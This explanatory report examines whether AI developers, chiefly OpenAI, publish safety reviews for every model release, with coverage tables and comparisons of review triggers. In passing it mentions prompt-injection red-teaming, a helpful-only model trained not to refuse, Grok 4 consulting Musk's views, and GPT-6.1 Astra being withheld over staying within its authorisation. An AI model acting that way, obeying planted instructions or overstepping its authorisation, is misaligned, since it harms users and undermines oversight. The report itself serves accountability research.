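# Whether AI developers apply pre-deployment safety review to all of their models

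## What a pre-deployment safety review is

A pre-deployment safety review is the testing, expert judgement and approval that an AI developer carries out before releasing a model to users. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Several publish the results at length. But developers now release models in families of smaller, faster and stronger versions, and the published results do not always cover every version.

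On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. Paying customers could use both, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the safety results for Thinking. Pro, which OpenAI offered to people who wanted maximum performance, had no system card of its own. OpenAI may have skipped a review of Pro, or carried one out and kept it private.

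### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and who decides. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risk, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, but only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard to draw those abilities out.

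OpenAI's main policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. By August, OpenAI was preparing a third version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

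A system card is the public report on a particular release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018 as a short note on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued that documents about the model alone fall short because risk arises in the whole product. Developers still use different names for these reports. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft writes "transparency notes" for its Copilot products. Searching for only one of these names can therefore miss a release's report.

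### The steps of a review

A review starts with a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to serious harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cybersecurity, its staff looked at past incidents of the kinds that could lead to such harm and found that each had required the ability to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from end to end, and operate consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery.

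Capability tests then measure those skills. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used professional hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real weaknesses in web applications, and a "cyber range" of 15 attack scenarios on imitation networks. The model passed 11 of the scenarios, meaning it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts at each. OpenAI says that top scores on all three tests would not prove that a model can attack well-defended targets, since the range has no active defenders. It still treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability.

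In red-teaming, the next step, people deliberately try to make the model or product misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records more than 5,000 hours of this work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards before release. A fixed benchmark would probably have missed some of those faults, because nobody had written them down yet.

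Tests of safeguards check whether the protections hold, and their results can differ greatly from those of capability tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the same agent tasks to the ordinary version of GPT-5's reasoning model and to a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. The ordinary version refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced humans. A reviewer needs both results because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

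Somebody then has to interpret the scores, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Twelve days after Thinking, OpenAI released the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Mini scored below GPT-5 on three of four biology benchmarks, but above it on three when OpenAI counted mini's refusals as correct answers, a deliberately cautious assumption. OpenAI still placed mini below its High threshold, mainly because of a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. In that trial, novices with access to mid-2025 AI models completed the key virology workflow 5.2% of the time, against 6.6% for novices with only the internet.

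That trial deserves more weight than multiple-choice scores. But its pooled estimate of how novices performed with AI access ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times the internet-only rate. That range is consistent with AI helping substantially, so OpenAI's conclusion is firmer than the range supports. OpenAI also used the trial to revise its view of GPT-5, which it had treated as High at launch as a precaution.

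OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two internal documents that inform approval: a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI has strengthened its requirements since a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

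Publication is the last step, though developers keep updating cards afterwards. OpenAI added the mini results to the Thinking card on 17 March and updated another section on 24 April. It helps to note the date of the copy when relying on a card.

### Who takes part

Machine-learning researchers run the tests and know how to get a model's best performance, but few of them can tell, as biologists and chemists can, whether a suggested fix to a laboratory protocol would work. For one OpenAI benchmark, scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves and planted errors in them, and 12 other experts took the test to provide a human baseline. But biologists working alone would tend to underrate a model, since a plain question rarely brings out all it can do. Cybersecurity specialists are also limited to their own field. They can judge whether an attack is realistic but know little about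 how to assess a conversation with a suicidal user.

Child-safety specialists look for harms that a severe-risk framework leaves out, because a framework with a threshold of thousands of casualties does not cover the abuse of one child. Microsoft's red team used more than 70 internal experts to test GPT-5's reasoning model across 18 harm areas, including child safety. Child-safety specialists working alone would have no reason to test a model for weapons knowledge.

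Policy staff write the rules that define a bad answer, and graders score the model against them. If a rule is badly written, a model can get an excellent score while behaving harmfully. Policy staff rely on technical colleagues to test whether the model follows the rules. Lawyers know which releases carry legal duties but cannot judge whether a test was good.

Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers set in training, because a thief who copies them gets the model without the monitoring around it. They need the other disciplines to tell them how dangerous a stolen copy would be. Theft and internal misuse can happen before any public release. For that reason, METR told OpenAI that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best moment to act would already have passed.

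### Models, systems, variants and snapshots

Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine and a system to the whole car, since an engine needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. A system includes the model and its interface, tools, filters and monitoring. A variant is a version of a model that differs from another in size, settings, fine-tuning, compression or added tools. A snapshot is a version that stays fixed after the developer makes it. The GPT-5 family of August 2025 includes all four.

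| Name | What it is | Term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | A router that sends each question to a fast or a reasoning model, with safeguards around them | System |
| gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking | The fast model and the reasoning model | Models |
| gpt-5-main-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smaller versions | Variants by size |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | The reasoning model with parallel test-time compute, which runs it several times on one problem and combines or chooses among the answers | Variant by setting |
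| gpt-5-thinking, July 13 | The dated version that SecureBio tested | Snapshot |

It matters which snapshot of a model testers examined, because a model can change after testing and keep the same name. Two outside groups, the security company Irregular and the deception-testing group Apollo Research, examined a "near-final" version of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their findings probably apply to the released model too, but they describe a slightly different version.

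A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In cyber-range tests without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the scenarios in 30 attempts at each, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice. OpenAI attributed the difference to the smaller model's tendency to work for longer.

That result bears on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Laws and policies use it to pick out frontier models because a developer can calculate it before running any test. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data:

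training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

California classifies a model as frontier if its training uses more than 10^26 operations. A model with one trillion parameters would cross that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. This would take a little under five months on 20,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second. The threshold excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions, so a developer can make a product stronger by letting it work longer or running it many times without adding to the training total.

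### Tested, tested equally, approved, published

People who argue about missing system cards often run four claims together.

The first claim is that the developer tested the model. Good evidence is test results under that model's exact name or a report from an outside tester. Outsiders can also test a product once it is on sale, which can show what the product does but not what the developer knew before launch. For example, in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parv Mahajan and a co-author report that they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake. They saw a marked improvement and found no published safety results to check it against.

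It is harder to establish whether the developer tested the model as thoroughly as its others. An outsider can compare lists of tests. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, has cyber-range results, while the appendix for mini lists only the hacking puzzles and the web benchmark. OpenAI may not have run the range on mini, or it may have run it and left the result out.

The evidence that a model was approved under the stated procedure is almost entirely the developer's word. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group found the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking sufficient, but it keeps the full Safeguards Report private, partly because the details could help attackers. In a later account, OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Better evidence would be a dated decision that names the exact model snapshot and that an auditor or regulator with access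 to the internal files has seen.

Whether a developer published a card is the only claim that an outsider can check independently, and also the easiest to read too much into. A published card may describe a superficial review, and a developer may review a model without publishing a card. Mahajan and a co-author acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested GPT-5.4 Pro internally, but offered to bet that any such tests were less comprehensive than those for Thinking. Their offer is a fair way to express a suspicion, but it should not be cited as a finding.

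### Should every release have its own review?

Those who say yes start from the product that people can use. Mahajan and the co-author argue that releasing a very strong system without public safety results sets a bad precedent and gives researchers a false picture of current risks. After a reader pointed out that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra machinery around it, Mahajan and the co-author corrected the post but kept their recommendations. Another comment on the post quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on the earlier o3-pro. Brundage argued that the term "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters, and that a company which thinks a full assessment is unnecessary should say so.

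The other position is that developers should put more review effort into riskier models. Experts have limited time, and repeating tests on a near-identical model leaves them less of it for a new one. OpenAI says that frequent releases call for automated tests that can keep up, with deeper checks from time to time, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that when two products share the same weights, a proper review of the underlying model should already allow for whatever a malicious user might build around it.

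That argument depends on how good the original tests were. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs or different software around the model could reveal more capability. So the case for reusing results is strong where the first model fell well short of a threshold, but weak where it came close. Reviewing everything, taken literally, would require fresh tests for every change of setting, and most of those tests would reveal nothing new. OpenAI's later practice falls between these two approaches. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally applies the base model's results to the Pro version, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

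## Listing every release and matching it to a safety report

A coverage check has to start from the products a developer offered to users, because a list built from safety reports would omit any model without one. Once every release has its own line, the next step is to search for a report on each.

### Where releases and reports appear

No single source names every release. The fullest for OpenAI is its *Changelog*, a dated record of changes to the API, the service through which programmers use its models. The *Changelog* has no entry for gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, and its entry for GPT-5.2 leaves out the Pro version. A public register of software versions, endoflife.date, lists all three models but excludes previews, models available only through ChatGPT, and Daybreak Blue and Red, OpenAI's offerings for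 approved cybersecurity defenders.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover ChatGPT releases. Launch announcements show which products a model went into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for instance, names ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API. Download pages on a repository such as Hugging Face are worth checking for open-weight models, which a developer may never sell through its own API.

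These sources often disagree about dates. The register dates o3-pro to 16 April 2025, the day o3 came out, while OpenAI's changelog dates it to 10 June. The register dates GPT-5.3-Codex to 5 February 2026 and the changelog to 24 February, but in this case both are probably right, since the changelog records only when the model reached the API. The best date for judging whether a card was late is the first day anyone outside the company could use the model.

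The cards can be hard to find. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents under various titles, including "system card", "model card", "addendum" and "update". The GPT-6.2 card, then about a week old, was not among them. On 5 September, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) recorded that OpenAI had removed several card links from another of its safety pages and added a "Load more" button. A card that disappears from such a page may only have moved behind the button, so it is worth saving a copy of each card when you find it.

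Some results do not appear in any card. OpenAI also runs a safety evaluations hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that the hub has figures on hallucinations, harmful content and attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In a filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that it includes outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". A thorough search therefore includes the testers' own websites.

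### What counts as one entry

The simplest rule is to give one entry to each new model name that any API customer can use or anyone can download. The OpenAI table below follows this rule, although the rule leaves out a good deal of what people use.

A list that starts at general release misses any outside use during previews. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners early access to the GPT-5.6 family at the request of the US government. General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the day the preview began, so the public had the card throughout. By contrast, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, under the label "Experimental". The label meant that the model might change, but the public could already use it.

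Modes are easier to miss because they may not have their own names. OpenAI sold its Pro versions under separate API names through GPT-5.5, then made Pro a setting with GPT-5.6. The register now directs users of o3-pro to GPT-6.1 Sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro". Customers can still pay for the extra computing, but it no longer appears in a list of model names. A developer's coverage rate can therefore rise without any additional testing.

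Specialised versions often have restricted access, so the rule excludes them as well. OpenAI has released two cybersecurity models (GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber) and two for the life sciences (GPT-Rosalind and GPT-6 Rosalind). GPT-6 Cyber has its own card and GPT-6 Rosalind has an addendum, but it is unclear whether the earlier two have reports. A missing report would arguably matter most for these four models, since OpenAI built them for work that can also do harm. On 24 November, OpenAI added four healthcare configurations, each of which pairs an existing model with software for clinical questions and counts as a variant of that model.

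Two models sometimes share one name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while users of Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the old one. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the versions "July" and "August", and a list that matches reports to models should also distinguish them.

A safety report can also cover something that is not a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A developer may also withhold a model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly over how well it stayed within its authorisation. Because that model never came out, it doesn't belong in a list of releases, but a company's internal list should include it.

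### OpenAI's releases from April 2025 to November 2026

The table covers general-purpose and coding models. It leaves out image, video, voice and moderation models, as well as the restricted models and configurations described above. A chat version that launched alongside a main model is listed in the same row. Dates are API release dates, except for gpt-oss.

"Own card" means a report that OpenAI published for that launch, whether for one model or several. "Addendum" includes appendices and updates to an existing card. "None found" means OpenAI declined to publish a report or outsiders looked for one and didn't find it. "Not established" means the available records don't show which of these applies.

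| Date | Models | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | None found |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Own card (shared) |
| 15 May 2025 | codex-mini-latest | Not established |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | Covered by the o3 card |
| 24 Jun 2025 | o3-deep-research, o4-mini-deep-research | Not established |
| 5 Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Own card (shared) |
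| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Own card (shared) |
| 23 Sep 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Addendum |
| 6 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 pro | Covered by the GPT-5 card |
| 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Addendum |
| 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex mini | Not established |
| 4 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Own card |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Addendum |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | None found |
| 14 Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Addendum |
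| 24 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Own card |
| 3 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Own card |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Own card |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | None found |
| 17 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | Addendum |
| 17 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 nano | Not established |
| 24 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Own card |
| 24 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Covered by the GPT-5.5 card |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna | Own card (shared) |
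| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Own card |
| 22 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Addendum |
| 29 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Not established |
| 26 Oct 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Own card (shared) |

Of the 41 model names, 18 have their own card, eight have an addendum and three rely on another model's card. No one has found a report for another five, and the remaining seven are unresolved.

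GPT-6.1 Sol shows why the last two groups need separate labels. The change log in OpenAI's Astra card lists the appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and the one for dots on 29 September, the day GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale. As of 20 October, the log had no entry for GPT-6.1 Sol. The missing entry is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't justify the label "none found", because OpenAI could have published a separate card.

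A system card that covers several models can still assess each one separately. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a classification for each of its three models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models with different classifications. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra, but not Sol, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The card's title alone does not show that OpenAI assessed them separately.

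The coverage rate depends heavily on the unit being counted. The third column below includes only the reports confirmed in the table, and the fourth shows the result if every unresolved model also has one.

| Unit | Total | With a report | If all unresolved models have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, such as GPT-5.4 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 12 (92%) |
| Launch day | 24 | 20 (83%) | 23 (96%) |
| Model name | 41 | 29 (71%) | 36 (88%) |
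| Model name, not counting reports borrowed from another model | 41 | 26 (63%) | 33 (80%) |

The first two rows count a whole family or release day as covered if at least one of its models is. OpenAI's only gap by family is GPT-4.1, which the company said was not a frontier model. The gaps also include GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro when each model name is counted separately. OpenAI's record therefore looks better in the family count than in the bottom row, even if both counts are accurate.

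The model name is the better unit for judging a review programme because a customer chooses a model by name. However, counting by name misses versions offered only as settings. If all five Pro versions had been settings from the start, the table would have left them out and shown three confirmed gaps instead of five. A reviewer can avoid this by including a line for any setting that the developer advertises as more capable.

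These records are not enough to reliably calculate the share of snapshots that have a matching safety report. OpenAI's changelog has six entries between May and November 2026 for "chat-latest", a name that always points to a recent ChatGPT model. The August entry matches the card for the new GPT-5.6 versions. The October entry may match a document in OpenAI's card index titled "GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update", but the shared month is weak evidence that the two describe the same snapshot.

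### xAI's releases in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a useful comparison because its practice changed during the year.

| Date | Model | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Grok 3 | None found |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | None at launch, own card in August |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Not established |
| Aug 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Own card |
| Sep 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | Own card |
| Nov 2025 | Grok 4.1 | Own card |

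Three of the six releases had a card at launch, and a fourth, Grok 4, had one by the end of the year. Whether Grok 4 counts as covered depends on the date of the check. A single "yes" or "no" would hide the delay, so it is better to record the dates of first public access and of the first report. Grok 4 Heavy uses parallel test-time compute, as OpenAI's Pro versions do, so it is also unclear whether the ordinary model's card is enough.

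### What a missing or late card proves

Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all reached users before their cards did. The companies explained themselves to very different degrees.

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025. It published the tool's system card on 25 February, as it extended access to more subscribers. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had carried out safety testing and governance reviews before giving the tool to its first users. If that is right, OpenAI was late only in publishing the work. But this is the company's own account, published 23 days after launch.

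Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release, through "development" and "assurance" evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no model card. Critics said Google had broken its voluntary commitments. Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after launch.

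Nolan and Kahn also asked Google whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing, as it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. Google did not answer this question in its reply. It may still have shared the model with the institutes, but the promise of a model card does not show that it did, since a developer can publish a card without any government testing.

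Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the situation to bringing a car to market and looking into its safety afterwards. That would fit a company that had skipped its tests, but by Google's account, it had run them and was slow to publish the results. In either case, a customer choosing a model in early April would have had no test results to consult.

Grok 4 had the longest delay. xAI released it on 9 July 2025 without a card, and the card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. xAI did not reply when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. He said on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results, Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher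 at the rival company Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

In the meantime, users had found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said that it had investigated and changed the model's prompts. The episode does not prove that nobody had tested the model, because a developer can test for help with weapons and still miss odd behaviour in political conversations. Hendrycks's statement concerned dangerous capabilities, so it could be true without covering this problem.

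On 17 July, outsiders could say only that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. The August card did not fully settle whether xAI had tested the model before launch. It showed that xAI had results by 20 August, but xAI could have run many of the usual tests in the six weeks after launch. A card can show whether testing came first only if it gives the test dates.

A missing card can still be evidence, and how strong it is depends on the developer's habits. Suppose that a developer never publishes a card for a model it has not tested. Let *u* be the share of its releases that it does not test, and *p* the chance that it has published a card by the date of the check for a model that it did test. Then:

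probability of no testing, given no card = u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − p))

Suppose a developer leaves one release in ten untested. If it publishes cards for 95% of the models it does test, a model without a card has a 69% chance of being untested. If it publishes cards for only half of them, the chance falls to 18%. These inputs are invented, and nobody outside a company knows the real value of *u*. But the formula shows that a missing card is stronger evidence of missing tests when a company publishes cards for most of the models it tests.

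According to Nolan, xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without disclosing any safety testing. The missing card in July was therefore normal for xAI, and outsiders could infer little from it about whether the company had tested this particular model. At a company that almost always publishes, a missing card would have been much stronger evidence that something had gone wrong. But outsiders also have less reason to believe that a developer that rarely publishes tests its models at all.

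## Deciding which releases get a full review

The large developers do not promise to run their whole set of tests on every release. Instead, each has written triggers, which are conditions that make a review or a report compulsory. The wording of these triggers largely determines whether a mini version, a fine-tuned version or an update gets its own tests.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a section called "Testing scope". It covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples of "covered" deployments:

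- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes the earlier reports a poor fit
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

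A model can reach the threshold and still fall outside the general rule if an existing report already addresses the risk. For example, if OpenAI has already built filters for a model rated High in biology, the rule might not cover a second model with similar abilities behind the same filters. The second model would be covered if it counted as a frontier model, but the section does not define that term beyond naming o1 and o3 as examples. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

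In a footnote, OpenAI adds that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantises (compresses by storing their numbers less precisely) from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The exception is when OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This shortcut was useful in April 2025, when OpenAI believed that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. It is much less useful now that OpenAI rates its main models High or above, because the footnote does not cover versions of those models.

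Every covered model goes through automated tests, but it gets a full review, including slower work by experts and outside testers, only if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", so it could test a covered model, decide that the deployment was not major, and publish nothing without violating the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, relies on legal definitions instead. It covers frontier models as California defines them and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Both definitions depend heavily on training compute. Its definition of severe harm is much broader than the Preparedness Framework's and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A small model can still fall outside the newer framework, even if it could do great harm, because it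 took too little compute to train.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published the third version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dates back to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI kept using the old version in the meantime. Under that version, it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

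In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It did not publish an update in time, so Version 2 of the framework is still the text to check a release against, along with rules OpenAI has since announced in blog posts.

### What other developers promise

Anthropic has changed what triggers a full review under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on Risk Reports, which cover Anthropic's models together and appear every three to six months. If the company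 releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model affects the latest analysis. A regular schedule avoids disputes over whether a model is "notably" more capable, but a small model released just after one report might not be covered until the next one, months later.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed numbers. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This wording is more sensible for a company that makes many kinds of model, but outsiders can no longer calculate when a test is due.

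Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft screens its most advanced models on general benchmarks during and after training, then more closely examines those that reach frontier level. Meta's 2025 framework applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Meta updated and renamed the document in April 2026, and it still focuses on the company's most advanced models. xAI's August 2025 framework is clearer about the scores a model must achieve than about which releases must be tested. For example, it sets a maximum rate of dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark.

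### Running one small model through the triggers

These triggers depend on training compute, measured capability, a new kind of access or elapsed time. An invented example helps to compare them.

Suppose a developer trains a flagship model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. The developer gives the flagship a full review, rates it High in biology and adds filters. Four months later, the developer distils a small model with 20 billion parameters, using 5 trillion tokens generated by the flagship. On the developer's biology test, the flagship scores 80, the new small model 72, and the small model it replaces 60. Customers will use the new model through the same service, with the same filters.

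| Kind of trigger | Rule | Does the small model need a full review? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, as in California's definition | No, it took about 6 × 10^23 |
| Capability compared with the best models | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models, as in Meta's 2025 framework | No, it scores 8 points below the flagship |
| Capability compared with the previous version | Performs materially better, as in Google DeepMind's framework | Probably, since it scores 12 points higher |
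| New kind of access | Customers can fine-tune it or download the weights, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, unless the developer allows either |
| Elapsed time | Six months of accumulated improvements, as in Anthropic's 2024 policy | Not for another two months |

Whether the small model crosses the compute threshold depends on what the developer counts. The flagship used roughly 5 × 10^24 operations (2 × parameters × tokens) to write the training text, and counting those still leaves the small model well below the threshold. Counting the flagship's own training as well puts it over. If the flagship's training is not counted, the small model gets most of the flagship's score with 0.5% of the flagship's training compute, so distillation weakens the link between a model's compute and what it can do.

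A capability trigger tracks risk more closely, but the developer has to run some tests before it knows whether to run the rest. OpenAI's phrase "unexpectedly significant" has this problem, since nobody can notice an unexpected increase in a model they have not measured. The trigger works only if every release gets at least a short set of tests. It also depends on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison, because a new model can be much more capable than its predecessor without surpassing the flagship.

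A capability trigger also misses whatever the developer has chosen not to measure. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had decided to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. A model that became far more persuasive, but no better at biology, cyberattacks or AI research, would not trigger the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework does include harmful manipulation, but in it OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may handle the risk better than testing before release.

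In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the text before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open mathematics problems, and that OpenAI expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

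Perplexity would be a poor way to choose which variants to review, even if it might work as a brake on the largest training runs. Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A Pro version that runs the same weights several times would have the same perplexity as the ordinary version.

An access trigger would require a full review of the invented model if the developer let people download it. The filters would no longer apply, and neither would the report that relied on them. Access also affects what the tests should include. OpenAI writes that if it plans to release a model's weights, its testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker might. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI had promised to test models fine-tuned for misuse, and not only when it planned to release the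 weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He had a point, since OpenAI left this change out of its list of key changes.

A time-based trigger is the only kind that doesn't require anyone to notice a difference, and it can catch an old model that has become more dangerous because people have built better tools around it. OpenAI's newer framework includes a check every six months on whether to update the safety reports for its most capable frontier models. But OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI never went a month without a new release, so it could have used this exception often if each release was more capable than the last. The framework also states only that OpenAI "may" run "lighter-touch"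 tests when it updates a model.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to API customers on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model", so would not get a separate system card.

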